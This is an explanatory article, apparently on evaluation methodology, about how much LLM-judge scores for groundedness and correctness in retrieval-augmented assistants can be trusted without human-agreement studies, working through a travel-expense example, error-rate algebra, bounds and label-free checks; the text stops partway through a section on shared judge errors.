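# How far to trust LLM-judge scores for groundedness and correctness when no human-agreement study has been run

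## What groundedness and correctness scores measure, and how a judge produces them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and passes the best-matching passages, together with the question, to a language model, which writes the answer. Evaluators usually want to know whether each answer is supported by the passages (groundedness) and whether it is right (correctness). Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many teams use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade them, and report its average grade as a judge score.

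We use one example throughout. An employee asks their company's assistant, "How long do I have to file a travel expense claim?" The current policy, in force since January, allows 30 days from the end of the trip and requires a manager's approval for claims above $500. The previous policy, which allowed 60 days, is still in the document collection. The test set records "30 days from the end of the trip" as the reference answer, which is the answer its makers consider correct.

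### Two properties that can come apart

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support its claims. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) calls this property faithfulness and defines it as whether the claims "can be inferred from the context"; other writers call it support. In practice, an answer usually counts as correct if it agrees with the reference answer. Groundedness depends on what the search returned but correctness does not, so an answer can have either property, both, or neither.

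| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The search returns the current policy. Answer: "30 days." | The search returns the old policy. Answer: "60 days." |
| **Not grounded** | The search returns only a page about approval of claims above $500. Answer: "30 days." | The search returns the current policy. Answer: "90 days." |

The "60 days" answer is faithful to an outdated document, so the fault lies with the search or with whoever maintains the collection, not with the model that wrote the answer. No groundedness score can expose the error, because the passage supports the claim. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating language models, gives banking as a setting where this matters, because a grounded answer there may rest on a source that is stale, unauthorized or misattributed. The toolkit addresses this with separate checks that don't use a model, one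 of which compares the documents with the date of the decision.

The unsupported "30 days" is true, but the employee cannot confirm it from the passage the assistant retrieved. The model may have learned the rule in training or guessed a common limit that happened to be right. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) gives answers like this, and answers grounded in outdated evidence, as the reason to score groundedness and correctness separately. The two can differ widely. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a competition entry on scientific question answering, GPT-5.5 generally led the official leaderboard, yet its citation faithfulness was only 0.417. The team read the model's outputs and found that it was good at picking out relevant documents but typically wrote the details of its answers without relying on them.

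Some answers do not fit neatly into the table. "Claims above $500 need a manager's approval" is fully grounded but does not answer the question. "The documents do not say" makes no claim about the policy, so a groundedness check has little to assess, and it fails under many correctness scores even when it is the most honest reply available.

### Scoring groundedness

The procedure of Es and colleagues uses two prompts. The first gives the judge the question and the answer and asks it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second gives it the retrieved passages and those statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes-or-no verdict on each. The score is

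F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the judge found supported.

Suppose the search returns the current policy and the assistant replies: "You have 30 days from the end of the trip. Claims above $500 need your manager's approval. The company pays late claims at half the normal rate." The policy supports the first two statements and contains nothing about late claims, so F = 2/3, or about 0.67. The evaluator then averages F over the test set. The average doesn't show how the unsupported claims are spread across answers. A test set scores 0.67 if one in three claims in every answer is unsupported, but also if two thirds of the answers are fully supported and the rest contain no supported claims.

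Other tools grade the whole answer without splitting it. Ragas is now a software library, and its *Nvidia Metrics* documentation page describes a groundedness score based on two differently worded prompts. Under each prompt, the judge rates the response 0 (not grounded), 1 (partially grounded) or 2 (fully grounded), and the software halves each rating and averages the results. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, part of a commercial platform, returns "yes" or "no" with a rationale that lists the supported and unsupported statements. The reply about late claims would presumably get 0.5 from Ragas and "no" from Databricks. The same answer with one fault can therefore score 0.67, 0.5 or 0 depending on the method, even if no judge makes a mistake.

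Checks also vary in strictness. The check that Murugaraj and colleagues propose requires names, places and dates to match the passages exactly, and counts a partly supported claim as unsupported. An answer that dated the new policy to February would get no credit for that claim.

### Scoring correctness

To score correctness, the judge compares the answer with the reference answer. The simplest version is binary. The prompt in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) gives the judge the question, the expected answer and the system's response, and tells it to reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The judge should mark a response correct only if it contains an answer with the same meaning as the expected one, ignoring small spelling differences. A response that says the system doesn't know the answer is marked incorrect. The correctness score is the share of answers marked correct.

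Even this leaves the judge some discretion. "You have a month after you get back" is close to "30 days from the end of the trip", but two careful people could grade it differently.

A graded scale makes room for such cases. In the answer-accuracy metric of Ragas, the judge gives 4 if the response matches the reference exactly, 2 if it matches in part, and 0 if it is inaccurate or addresses a different question. The judge does this twice. The second prompt has different wording and swaps the roles of the two texts, so that the system's response stands where the reference stood. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, explain the swap as a guard against positional bias, the tendency of a judge to grade by where a text appears. With S₁ and S₂ for the two ratings, the score of one answer is

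score = ½ (S₁/4 + S₂/4).

If the "month" answer gets 4 from one prompt and 2 from the other, it scores ½ (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. The possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A score of 0.5 can come from two ratings of partial match, or from one rating of perfect match and one of no match. Anyone reporting the share of correct answers also has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can change the share.

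The score depends on the software around the judge as well as on how well the model judges. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.llm.models.llm_judge* adapts a grading system by Titericz and includes the full wording of two such prompts. For a 4, the first requires the answer to be equivalent to the reference "in all terms, topics, numbers, metrics, dates and units". The code then searches the judge's reply for the digits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in that order, and takes the first it finds. It accepts 3 and 1, which the prompt forbids, because models do not always follow instructions. As written, it would also read a reply of "0 out of 4" as full marks. If one of the two ratings fails, the code uses the other, and if both fail, the evaluator is supposed to leave the answer out of the average. *AuditKIT* instead treats an unreadable verdict as an error.

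### What the judge has in front of it

A groundedness judge has the evidence it needs in the prompt. The task takes good reading comprehension, such as recognising that "the end of the trip" and "the day you return" are probably the same date, but no knowledge of expense rules. Judging correctness against a reference answer is much the same, but without a reference it does require knowledge of the rules.

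*Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (Palnikov and Gavrilova, 2026) compares versions of an assistant that answers questions about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, received the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and rated the answer for groundedness and correctness. The paper reports the shares of answers rated 4 or higher. The test set also had reference answers, which one author had verified by hand. These were used to compute token F1, a measure of word overlap, but the judge did not see them.

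They define correctness as accuracy with respect to the provided context, so their design is consistent, but the two scores then measure nearly the same thing. If such a judge is given the old expense policy and the answer "60 days", nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer is wrong. The judge could mark it down only if it already had information about the January change, and it has no access to a private company's current rules. A reader who takes "correctness" in the ordinary sense would misread that score.

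If the prompt contains neither passages nor a reference, the judge has only what it learned in training, so in practice it must grade partly on plausibility. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) found that a judge can agree well with people overall but still struggle to grade answers to questions it could not answer itself. The paper recommends giving the judge a correct reference written by a person. A weaker judge (Qwen 2.5 7B) with good references agreed better with human graders than a stronger one (GPT-4o) with model-generated references.

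References also make judges more consistent with one another. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average agreement between pairs of 11 open-source judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when the prompt included a reference. The gain is modest, the tasks mostly involved following instructions rather than answering factual questions, and judges can agree on a wrong verdict.

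A reference does not fully stop a judge from using its own knowledge, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly against them. For each question, the judge saw one answer that matched the reference and one that did not, so blind guessing would score 50%. Randomly swapping the references on science questions cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%, which suggests that the problem is much smaller in some newer models. It could matter a good deal for a tax deadline that changed last month, but it probably matters little for a private expense policy, about which the judge has no prior belief.

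### Comparing the judge with people

A human-agreement study estimates how often a judge is right by having qualified people independently grade the same answers and comparing their grades with the judge's. Researchers often report the result as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each one gives each grade. With yes-or-no grades, the full comparison fits in a two-by-two table. The figures below are invented, for 200 answers to questions like the one about expenses.

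| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 144 | 10 | 154 |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Taking the human grades as the truth, which is itself an assumption, three quantities follow:

- Prevalence is the share of answers that are truly good: 160/200 = 80%.
- Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that the judge marks good: 144/160 = 90%.
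- Specificity is the share of truly bad answers that the judge marks bad: 30/40 = 75%.

Some papers, such as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), describe a judge by its true positive rate, which is sensitivity, and its false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. The same table works for groundedness, with "grounded" and "not grounded" as the grades.

The judge score here is 154/200 = 77%, which is close to the true 80% partly by luck. The judge rejected 16 good answers and accepted 10 bad ones, and these errors mostly cancelled out. It agreed with the human graders on 174 of the 200 answers (87%), but it accepted a quarter of the bad ones. A team without human grades has only the right-hand column, which shows that the judge passed 154 answers and failed 46. The team cannot tell how many answers in each group are good.

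Most teams that use LLM judges have not run a human-agreement study. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 language-generation papers from four conferences. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used an LLM judge and 16% checked one against human evaluation. Papers on question answering were about half as likely as others to include any human evaluation.

The usual reason for using an LLM judge is that expert grading is expensive. For their study of judges, Han and colleagues had three experts grade each of 1,994 answers, for a total of 5,982 grades. The graders needed a degree, relevant domain knowledge and earlier experience of evaluating RAG systems, and they completed training and a 350-task pilot before the main work began. Judges are also faster. Palnikov and Gavrilova tested 20 adapted models on 785 questions, which produced 15,700 answers, and then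 repeated the test under ten variants of the pipeline. No expert could keep up with that volume. They state that they ran no human-agreement study, and they list one as future work.

An agreement study needs only a sample of the answers, though, and cost does not always explain why a paper lacks one. Yang and colleagues found 433 papers that had already paid for human evaluation and also used an LLM judge. Of these, 179 never compared the two, although in about three quarters of the 179, people and the judge graded at least one of the same criteria.

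## What a judge score shows when nobody has checked the judge

Suppose an LLM judge marks 80% of the expense assistant's answers correct, and no expert has graded any of them. True accuracy could be 67%, 80% or 100%, depending on which mistakes the judge makes and how often.

### How judge errors enter the score

Write θ for true accuracy, the share of answers that really are correct, q₁ for the judge's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. The answers that the judge marks correct come from two groups. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction q₁ of them. Incorrect answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q₀ of them. The expected judge score is therefore

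p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

In the invented table of 200 graded answers, θ = 0.80, q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.75. The equation gives 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, which matches the judge score in the table. Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

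Subtracting θ from both sides shows which way the score is off:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) − θ(1 − q₁).

Wrong answers that the judge lets through push the score up, and right answers that it rejects push the score down. If most answers are wrong, there are many to let through and few to reject, so the score comes out too high. If most are right, it comes out too low. The two errors cancel at

θ* = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁).

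The score overstates true accuracy below this threshold and understates it above. For a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the threshold is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A system that is 50% correct would score 0.60 on average, and one that is 95% correct would score 0.87. A team that improved its assistant from 50% to 95% would therefore see a gain of 27 points instead of 45. A flawless assistant would score 0.90, and one that got everything wrong would score 0.30.

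The threshold depends on the relative rates of the two kinds of error. If a judge rarely rejects correct answers but often accepts wrong ones, the threshold is close to 1 and the judge scores nearly every system too high. A judge that passes every answer gives every system a score of 1, however many of the answers are wrong.

Large errors occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gave judges a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without the final answer letter or an answer key, and asked whether the reasoning led to the correct option. On law questions, Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 0.33, but Mistral Large, acting as the judge, scored it at 0.72, mainly because it accepted most of the wrong responses. A judge given a reference answer should do better, but how much better has to be measured.

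### One score, many possible accuracies

A team with an unchecked judge knows the score p and wants the true accuracy θ, but the equation has two other unknowns. The table below shows the true accuracy for three possible judges when the score is 0.80. For the moderate judge, 0.80 = 0.30 + 0.60·θ, so θ = 0.83.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | True accuracy behind a score of 0.80 | Share of verdicts that are right |
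|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Moderate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 87% |
| Strict | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 80% |

All three judges are clearly better than guessing. The last column gives the share of the 0.80-scoring test set on which the judge's verdict would be right. That share is 80% for both the lenient and the strict judge, even though a third of the answers are wrong if the judge is lenient and none are if it is strict. So a reader who knew the judge's overall accuracy would still need its two separate error rates to estimate how many answers are wrong.

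*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that with no limit on the judge's errors, the score is compatible with every value of θ, the true share of correct answers. The proof is a judge that marks 80% of answers correct whether or not they are right. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.2, so it produces a score of 0.80 for every θ from 0 to 1. The verdicts alone can't distinguish this judge from a good one. The same holds for a panel of several models, or one model prompted many times, as long as nobody has outside information about their errors.

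Assuming that the judge is better than chance does not help much. A judge that passes 81% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones meets that condition, but would give a score of 0.80 to a system that is only 50% correct. Chen and colleagues also show that if a method's confidence intervals are to contain θ at least 95% of the time whatever the judge's errors, at least 90% of those intervals must run from 0 to 1.

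The range narrows once there is a floor under both error rates. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then Chen and colleagues show that

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off there. With both floors at 0.8, a score of 0.80 means that θ lies between 0.75 and 1.00. The low end belongs to a judge that passes every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The high end belongs to a judge that rejects a fifth of the correct answers, when there are no wrong ones to accept.

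| Minimum assumed for both sensitivity and specificity | True accuracies that fit a score of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 to 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, these ranges are as tight as the assumptions allow. Even a demanding floor of 0.90 leaves 11 points of uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues intend the floors to be lower limits validated on labelled data. A team without such data can still state a floor as an assumption, which at least lets readers disagree with it. A floor taken from a published study is somewhat better than a guess, but its reliability depends on how closely the study's judge, prompts and answers resemble the team's own.

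### What the confidence interval leaves out

Reports often put a 95% confidence interval around a judge score. The usual formula is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of answers. For a score of 0.80 on 1,000 answers this gives 0.775 to 0.825. The interval allows for the luck of the draw: with another 1,000 questions of the same kind, the same judge would have given a slightly different score. It does not allow for the judge being wrong. All three true accuracies in the table of judges (0.67, 0.83 and 1.00) lie outside it.

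A larger test set makes this worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around p rather than θ, giving a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues simulated the moderate judge on sets of 1,000 answers at 21 levels of true accuracy, with 10,000 repetitions at each level. At all but a few levels, presumably those near the threshold of 0.75, the nominal 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. In Fiedler's law result, the interval also missed the true value, which was 0.33, while the interval around the score of 0.72 ran from 0.69 to 0.75.

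Grading more answers does not remove a judge's systematic biases. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare chatbot replies. It found that judges favoured the reply in the second position and that a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own provider. It concluded that more comparisons under the same protocol would not remove these effects.

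Asking the judge about each answer several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably fix its errors either. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a majority of independent calls is more likely to be right than a single call if the judge is right more than half the time, and less likely if it is right less than half the time. If a judge passes a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three independent calls passes it 65% of the time.

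Fiedler recommends that reports state which sources of randomness an interval covers. For an unchecked judge, the interval covers the sampling of questions, and perhaps repeated runs of the judge, but not the judge's errors.

### Comparing two systems when the judge errs equally on both

Many teams care less about absolute accuracy than about whether version B of their assistant beats version A. Comparisons can survive a poor judge. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, the term 1 − q₀ is in both scores and cancels out, which leaves

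p_B − p_A = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)·(θ_B − θ_A).

The first factor is Youden's J, a statistic from 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better or worse than chance, and negative for one that does worse. The lenient, moderate and strict judges above have J values of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, respectively.

As long as J is positive, the better system gets the higher expected score, but the expected gap in scores is the true gap multiplied by J. At J = 0.6, a true gap of 0.10 becomes an expected gap of 0.06. J cannot exceed 1, so under this assumption the expected gap is never larger than the true gap, though sampling error can make the observed gap larger. A smaller gap is also harder to tell from noise. Detecting it with the same confidence takes roughly 1/J² times as many questions, or about 2.8 times as many at J = 0.6.

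Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for these reasons that J is the right statistic for choosing a judge. Plain accuracy depends on how many good and bad answers the labelled set happens to contain, and J does not. One of their cases is a set of 1,000 chatbot responses of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. A judge with J = 0.61 was right on 85% of them, and a judge with J = 0.49 on 90%, because the latter did better on the harmless majority. Plain accuracy would have selected the judge that is worse at telling systems apart. The paper also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest J was the best at ranking systems in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest accuracy. (The paper reports "balanced accuracy", which is (J + 1)/2 and so puts judges in the same order.)

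### When the judge errs more on one system

The argument so far needs equal error rates, and nobody can confirm that from the scores. Suppose two assistants are both 70% correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both. Its specificity is 0.9 on assistant A and 0.6 on assistant B. The expected scores are

A: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.66
B: 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.75.

B appears nine points better than A. A would have to be 81% correct to match the score of B, which is 70% correct. In general, the order reverses when the judge favours the worse system by more than the true gap between the two. Ameur and colleagues derive this condition for scores corrected with one pair of error rates for all systems. It also holds for raw scores, because that correction doesn't change the order of the systems as long as J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is positive.

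This can happen even when the judge isn't told which system it is grading. Ameur and colleagues stress that the judge reads different material from each system, and that its errors can depend on the material. Assistant A's wrong answers might mostly be ones that plainly contradict the reference answer, such as "90 days", while B's might be near misses that a judge could accept, such as "30 days from the day you book". Length may also matter. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of software agents in which judges recognised far fewer successes in long records than in short ones, though they caution that length may not be the cause.

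The judge's own knowledge is another source of unequal errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. The researchers then used each model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. The overstatement was larger for models from the judge's own provider. A judge with independent reference answers, which these judges lacked, should be less prone to the problem.

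A judge may also prefer its own outputs, which *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* lists among the biases that can distort comparisons. Bias can disturb rankings even when the judge's overall accuracy is high, as in work by Dorner and colleagues cited in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026). Fiedler found a real comparison in which the judge's scores gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

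A judge's errors can also cancel by luck, so that the gap between two models is almost exactly right even though both scores are far too high. On Fiedler's law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 at 0.72 and Qwen 2.5 at 0.70, when the true figures were 0.33 and 0.31.

Larger gaps between two systems' scores are safer to trust, and the bounds of Chen and colleagues can be used to calculate how large a gap is enough. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both at least b on each system, the higher-scoring system is truly better whenever the gap exceeds 1 − b, even if the judge's error rates differ between systems. This is because the lowest accuracy consistent with the higher score is then above the highest accuracy consistent with the lower one. The gap must exceed 0.10 if b is 0.9 and 0.20 if b is 0.8, plus an allowance for sampling error. This is a worst-case rule, so many smaller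 gaps will also be real, but there is no way to tell which ones without checking the judge.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, tested how much rankings depend on the assumption of equal errors by letting the judges' errors vary more and more between models and recomputing the ranking each time. The correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95 on three of five benchmarks, but fell to 0.86 and 0.77 on the other two. The rankings held up well on MT-Bench, where the models were far apart, and less well on a mathematics benchmark where they were close together. There, ordinary 95% intervals for each model's rank contained the true rank only 37% of the time. Judges are therefore often least able to rank closely matched models, which are the ones people most want ranked.

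### Using an unchecked score

An unchecked judge is still useful for choosing which answers to read first. If J is positive, the answers it rejects contain a higher share of errors than the test set as a whole. In the invented table, 20% of all answers were wrong, compared with 65% of the rejected ones (30 of 46), so someone who reads the rejected answers first will find errors about three times as fast as someone who reads at random. They will also soon notice if the judge is no help. But reading only the rejected answers doesn't give the total number of errors, because it misses the 10 wrong answers among the 154 that the judge passed.

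The score can also show a large change within one system. If the questions, the judge model and its prompt stay the same and the score drops from 0.80 to 0.50 after an update to the document collection, something has very probably gone wrong. By the rule above, a floor of 0.8 on both rates is enough to establish that accuracy fell. A new search index mostly changes which facts reach the assistant, but a new model or a prompt that asks for fuller answers changes the length and style of the answers, which may change the judge's error rates.

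The score does not support a claim about absolute accuracy. If the judge marked 80% of answers correct, the report can say so, but it can't say that the assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, because nobody has measured the judge's error rates. For the reasons given above, the score also does not support a claim that one system is slightly better than another, even with a narrow confidence interval.

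Pass marks are unreliable for the same reason. Suppose a company will launch the assistant only if at least 80% of its answers are correct. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows that the pass mark for judge scores must be adjusted for the judge's error rates. An assistant that is exactly 80% correct would score 0.86 with the lenient judge, 0.78 with the moderate one and 0.66 with the strict one, so the company should use those marks. If it uses 0.80 for all three, the lenient judge will pass an assistant that is wrong a third of the time, and the strict judge will pass only a flawless one. A company that hasn't checked its judge doesn't know the judge's error rates, so it can't tell which mark to apply.

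### Graded scales

When a judge awards partial credit, the bias works the same way but involves more error rates. On a scale with k grades, the two rates become a k-by-k table that shows, for each true grade, the probability that the judge gives each grade.

Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items on a six-grade scale with a judge that tends towards the middle. The judge put about 312 items in the fourth grade, where 250 belonged, and too few in the top and bottom grades. Its average grade works out at 3.55, the same as the true average, because the errors at the two ends offset each other. But it put only 20% of items in the top two grades, where 25% belonged. An average and a share above a cut-off can therefore have quite different biases even when they are calculated from the same grades.

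Chen and colleagues' bounds on the share of truly good answers also apply to scores between 0 and 1, such as those of Ragas. The floors then apply to averages: truly good answers must score at least a on average, and truly bad ones at most 1 − b. With an average score of 0.80 and both floors at 0.8, the share of truly good answers is again between 0.75 and 1.00. The full distribution of scores can sometimes narrow this range.

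Comparisons between systems are less secure with graded scores than with yes-or-no verdicts. Vossler and colleagues prove that a judge that is better than chance and errs equally on all systems preserves their order on a two-level scale, but that this is not guaranteed with three or more levels. To see why, suppose a wrong answer is worth 0, a partly correct one 0.5 and a correct one 1, and the judge's only mistake is to give partly correct answers full marks.

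| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | True average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Assistant B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The judge applies the same rule to both assistants but still ranks them in the wrong order, because B gives many more answers of the kind the judge scores incorrectly.

Palnikov and Gavrilova turn grades into a yes-or-no score by counting answers rated 4 or higher. A cut-off like this makes the simple equation usable again but does not remove this difficulty. The answers below the cut-off include both near misses and complete failures. The judge will probably pass more of the near misses, so its specificity depends on how many of them each system produces.

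The choice of judge can matter a good deal on graded scales. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges between them put three different models in first place on MT-Bench. Qwen tied for first when it was the judge but came last by consensus. On a second benchmark, four of the five judges agreed on the whole order. *CyclicJudge* (2026) suggests that a subject-specific grading guide may have left less room for stylistic preferences.

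### Groundedness averaged over claims

For groundedness, the same equation applies to claims instead of answers. θ becomes the share of claims that the passages support, q₁ the share of supported claims that the judge marks as supported, and q₀ the share of unsupported claims that it marks as unsupported. Most evaluators average the claims within each answer first and then average across answers, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer. In that case, θ, q₁ and q₀ must use the same weights.

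Assistants that work from retrieved passages may make few unsupported claims, and the score then depends mostly on the judge's sensitivity. If 95% of claims are supported, the moderate judge gives an expected score of 0.87. It flags 13% of all claims, and only about a quarter of those are unsupported. That is still five times the rate in the whole set, so the flagged claims are worth reading, but a report that called 13% of claims unsupported would give more than twice the true rate.

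Splitting answers into statements adds an error that the equation does not cover. The reply about late claims contained three statements, two of them supported, and scored 0.67. If the judge had split "Claims above $500 need your manager's approval" into one statement about the need for approval and another about who gives it, the score would have been 0.75, with no change in the answer or in any verdict. A system can therefore score higher if its sentences split into many small, safe statements.

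Claims from the same answer also tend to succeed or fail together, since they rest on the same passages. An interval calculated as if 5,000 claims from 1,000 answers were independent will usually be too narrow. Ameur and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated coding tasks, grouped ten to a project. They found a false difference among eight equally good systems in 19% of runs when they treated the tasks as independent, but in only 3.5% when they compared whole projects. For groundedness, the natural unit of analysis is the answer, or the source document if many questions share one.

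Some evaluators report the share of answers in which every claim is supported, so a judge that wrongly rejects one claim fails the whole answer. If the judge correctly marks 90% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully supported answer with two claims 81% of the time and one with five claims 59% of the time. An assistant that writes longer answers would therefore score well below one that writes shorter answers, even if both were perfectly grounded.

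## Checks that need no human labels, and what each leaves untested

A team without expert grades can run checks that can reveal faults in an LLM judge. The first check, rerunning the judge on the same answers, takes minutes. Later checks require building test items, which takes longer but reveals more. A judge that fails a check has a fault worth fixing, but one that passes may still be wrong about many answers, because each check covers only certain kinds of error.

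### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

The team grades the same answers several times with one prompt, then again with a prompt that means the same in different words. It counts the answers whose verdict changes. Murugaraj and colleagues include a version of this check in their toolkit. For each answer, they run several judge models at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and compute

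agreement = 1 − (highest score − lowest score).

An answer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets an agreement of 0.5, and they suggest that a person look at such cases.

If two runs of a judge give different yes-or-no verdicts on the same answer, one verdict is wrong, so two runs that disagree on 10% of answers have an average error rate of at least 5%. Agreement between runs doesn't put a similar bound on the error rate. A judge that accepts "30 days from the day you book" because it overlooks the starting date will probably do so on every run. Murugaraj and colleagues warn that high agreement shows stability but doesn't guarantee correctness.

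In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) measured both the stability of a judge's labels and their agreement with humans. The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, decided whether cited documents supported the claims in a report, and its labels varied by less than 1.5% across temperatures. On a sample of 100 labels, its average kappa with two human assessors was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is respectable, since the assessors reached only 0.71 with each other, but no one could have predicted it from the stability figure.

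Rewording a prompt can also leave errors in place. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, a task close to judging groundedness. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each item. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items with the original prompt, 72.5% with a reworded one, 72.9% with the answer options in reverse order, and 71.8% at a higher temperature. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so accuracy is lower than on ordinary material.

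### Swapped order of answer and reference

A correctness judge reads an answer and a reference, and its verdict may depend on which comes first. To test this, the team swaps the two texts along with their labels and measures the share of verdicts that change.

Keeping the labels in place is important because swapping the roles of the two texts, as the second Ragas prompt does, can change the rating without any bias. Suppose the assistant answers "30 days from the end of the trip, and claims above $500 need approval", which contains everything in the reference answer. With the roles swapped, the judge gets a two-part reference and a response that covers half of it, so a rating of partial match would be reasonable.

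Order effects are well established for judges that choose between two answers. All nine of Kohli's judges favoured the first answer, although the prompt warned them against it. The effect may be smaller or larger when a judge grades one answer against a reference, so a team has to test its own prompt. Averaging scores over both orders can offset a preference for one position. Neither the test nor the averaging helps with mistakes that don't depend on order, such as treating "30 days" and "30 working days" as the same.

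### A second judge from another model family

The next step is to have a model from another company grade the same answers and to count how often the two judges agree. High agreement is only weak evidence that the scores are correct.

Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With yes-or-no verdicts they agree in both cases, so they agree on 68% of answers. If the team instead observes agreement of about 90%, two very different pairs of judges could have produced it.

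| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge 95% right, independent errors | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Each judge 80% right, mostly shared errors | 75% | 10% | 15% | 90% |

The team sees only the last column. In the second row, the two judges agree more often than the 68% expected of independent judges, because they make the same mistakes.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, for the same reason as with repeated runs. If two judges agree on 70% of answers, at least one of them is wrong on at least 15%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) generalizes this reasoning into a method that finds every set of judge error rates logically consistent with the verdicts, including sets in which the errors are correlated. Such a method can show that at least one judge is bad, but not that the judges are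 good, because judges that always agree could all be right or all be wrong.

### How often models share mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues, whose study of 71 models showed that judges overrate weaker models, also analysed answers from 349 models to the same 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. Every pair chose the same wrong option more often than random picking would predict.

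Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the 71-model set, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, while a shared company was associated with only 2.2 points more. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

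Those models were answering questions. Kohli measured shared errors among models acting as judges and converted them into a number of effective votes. With k judges and an average correlation r between their errors,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

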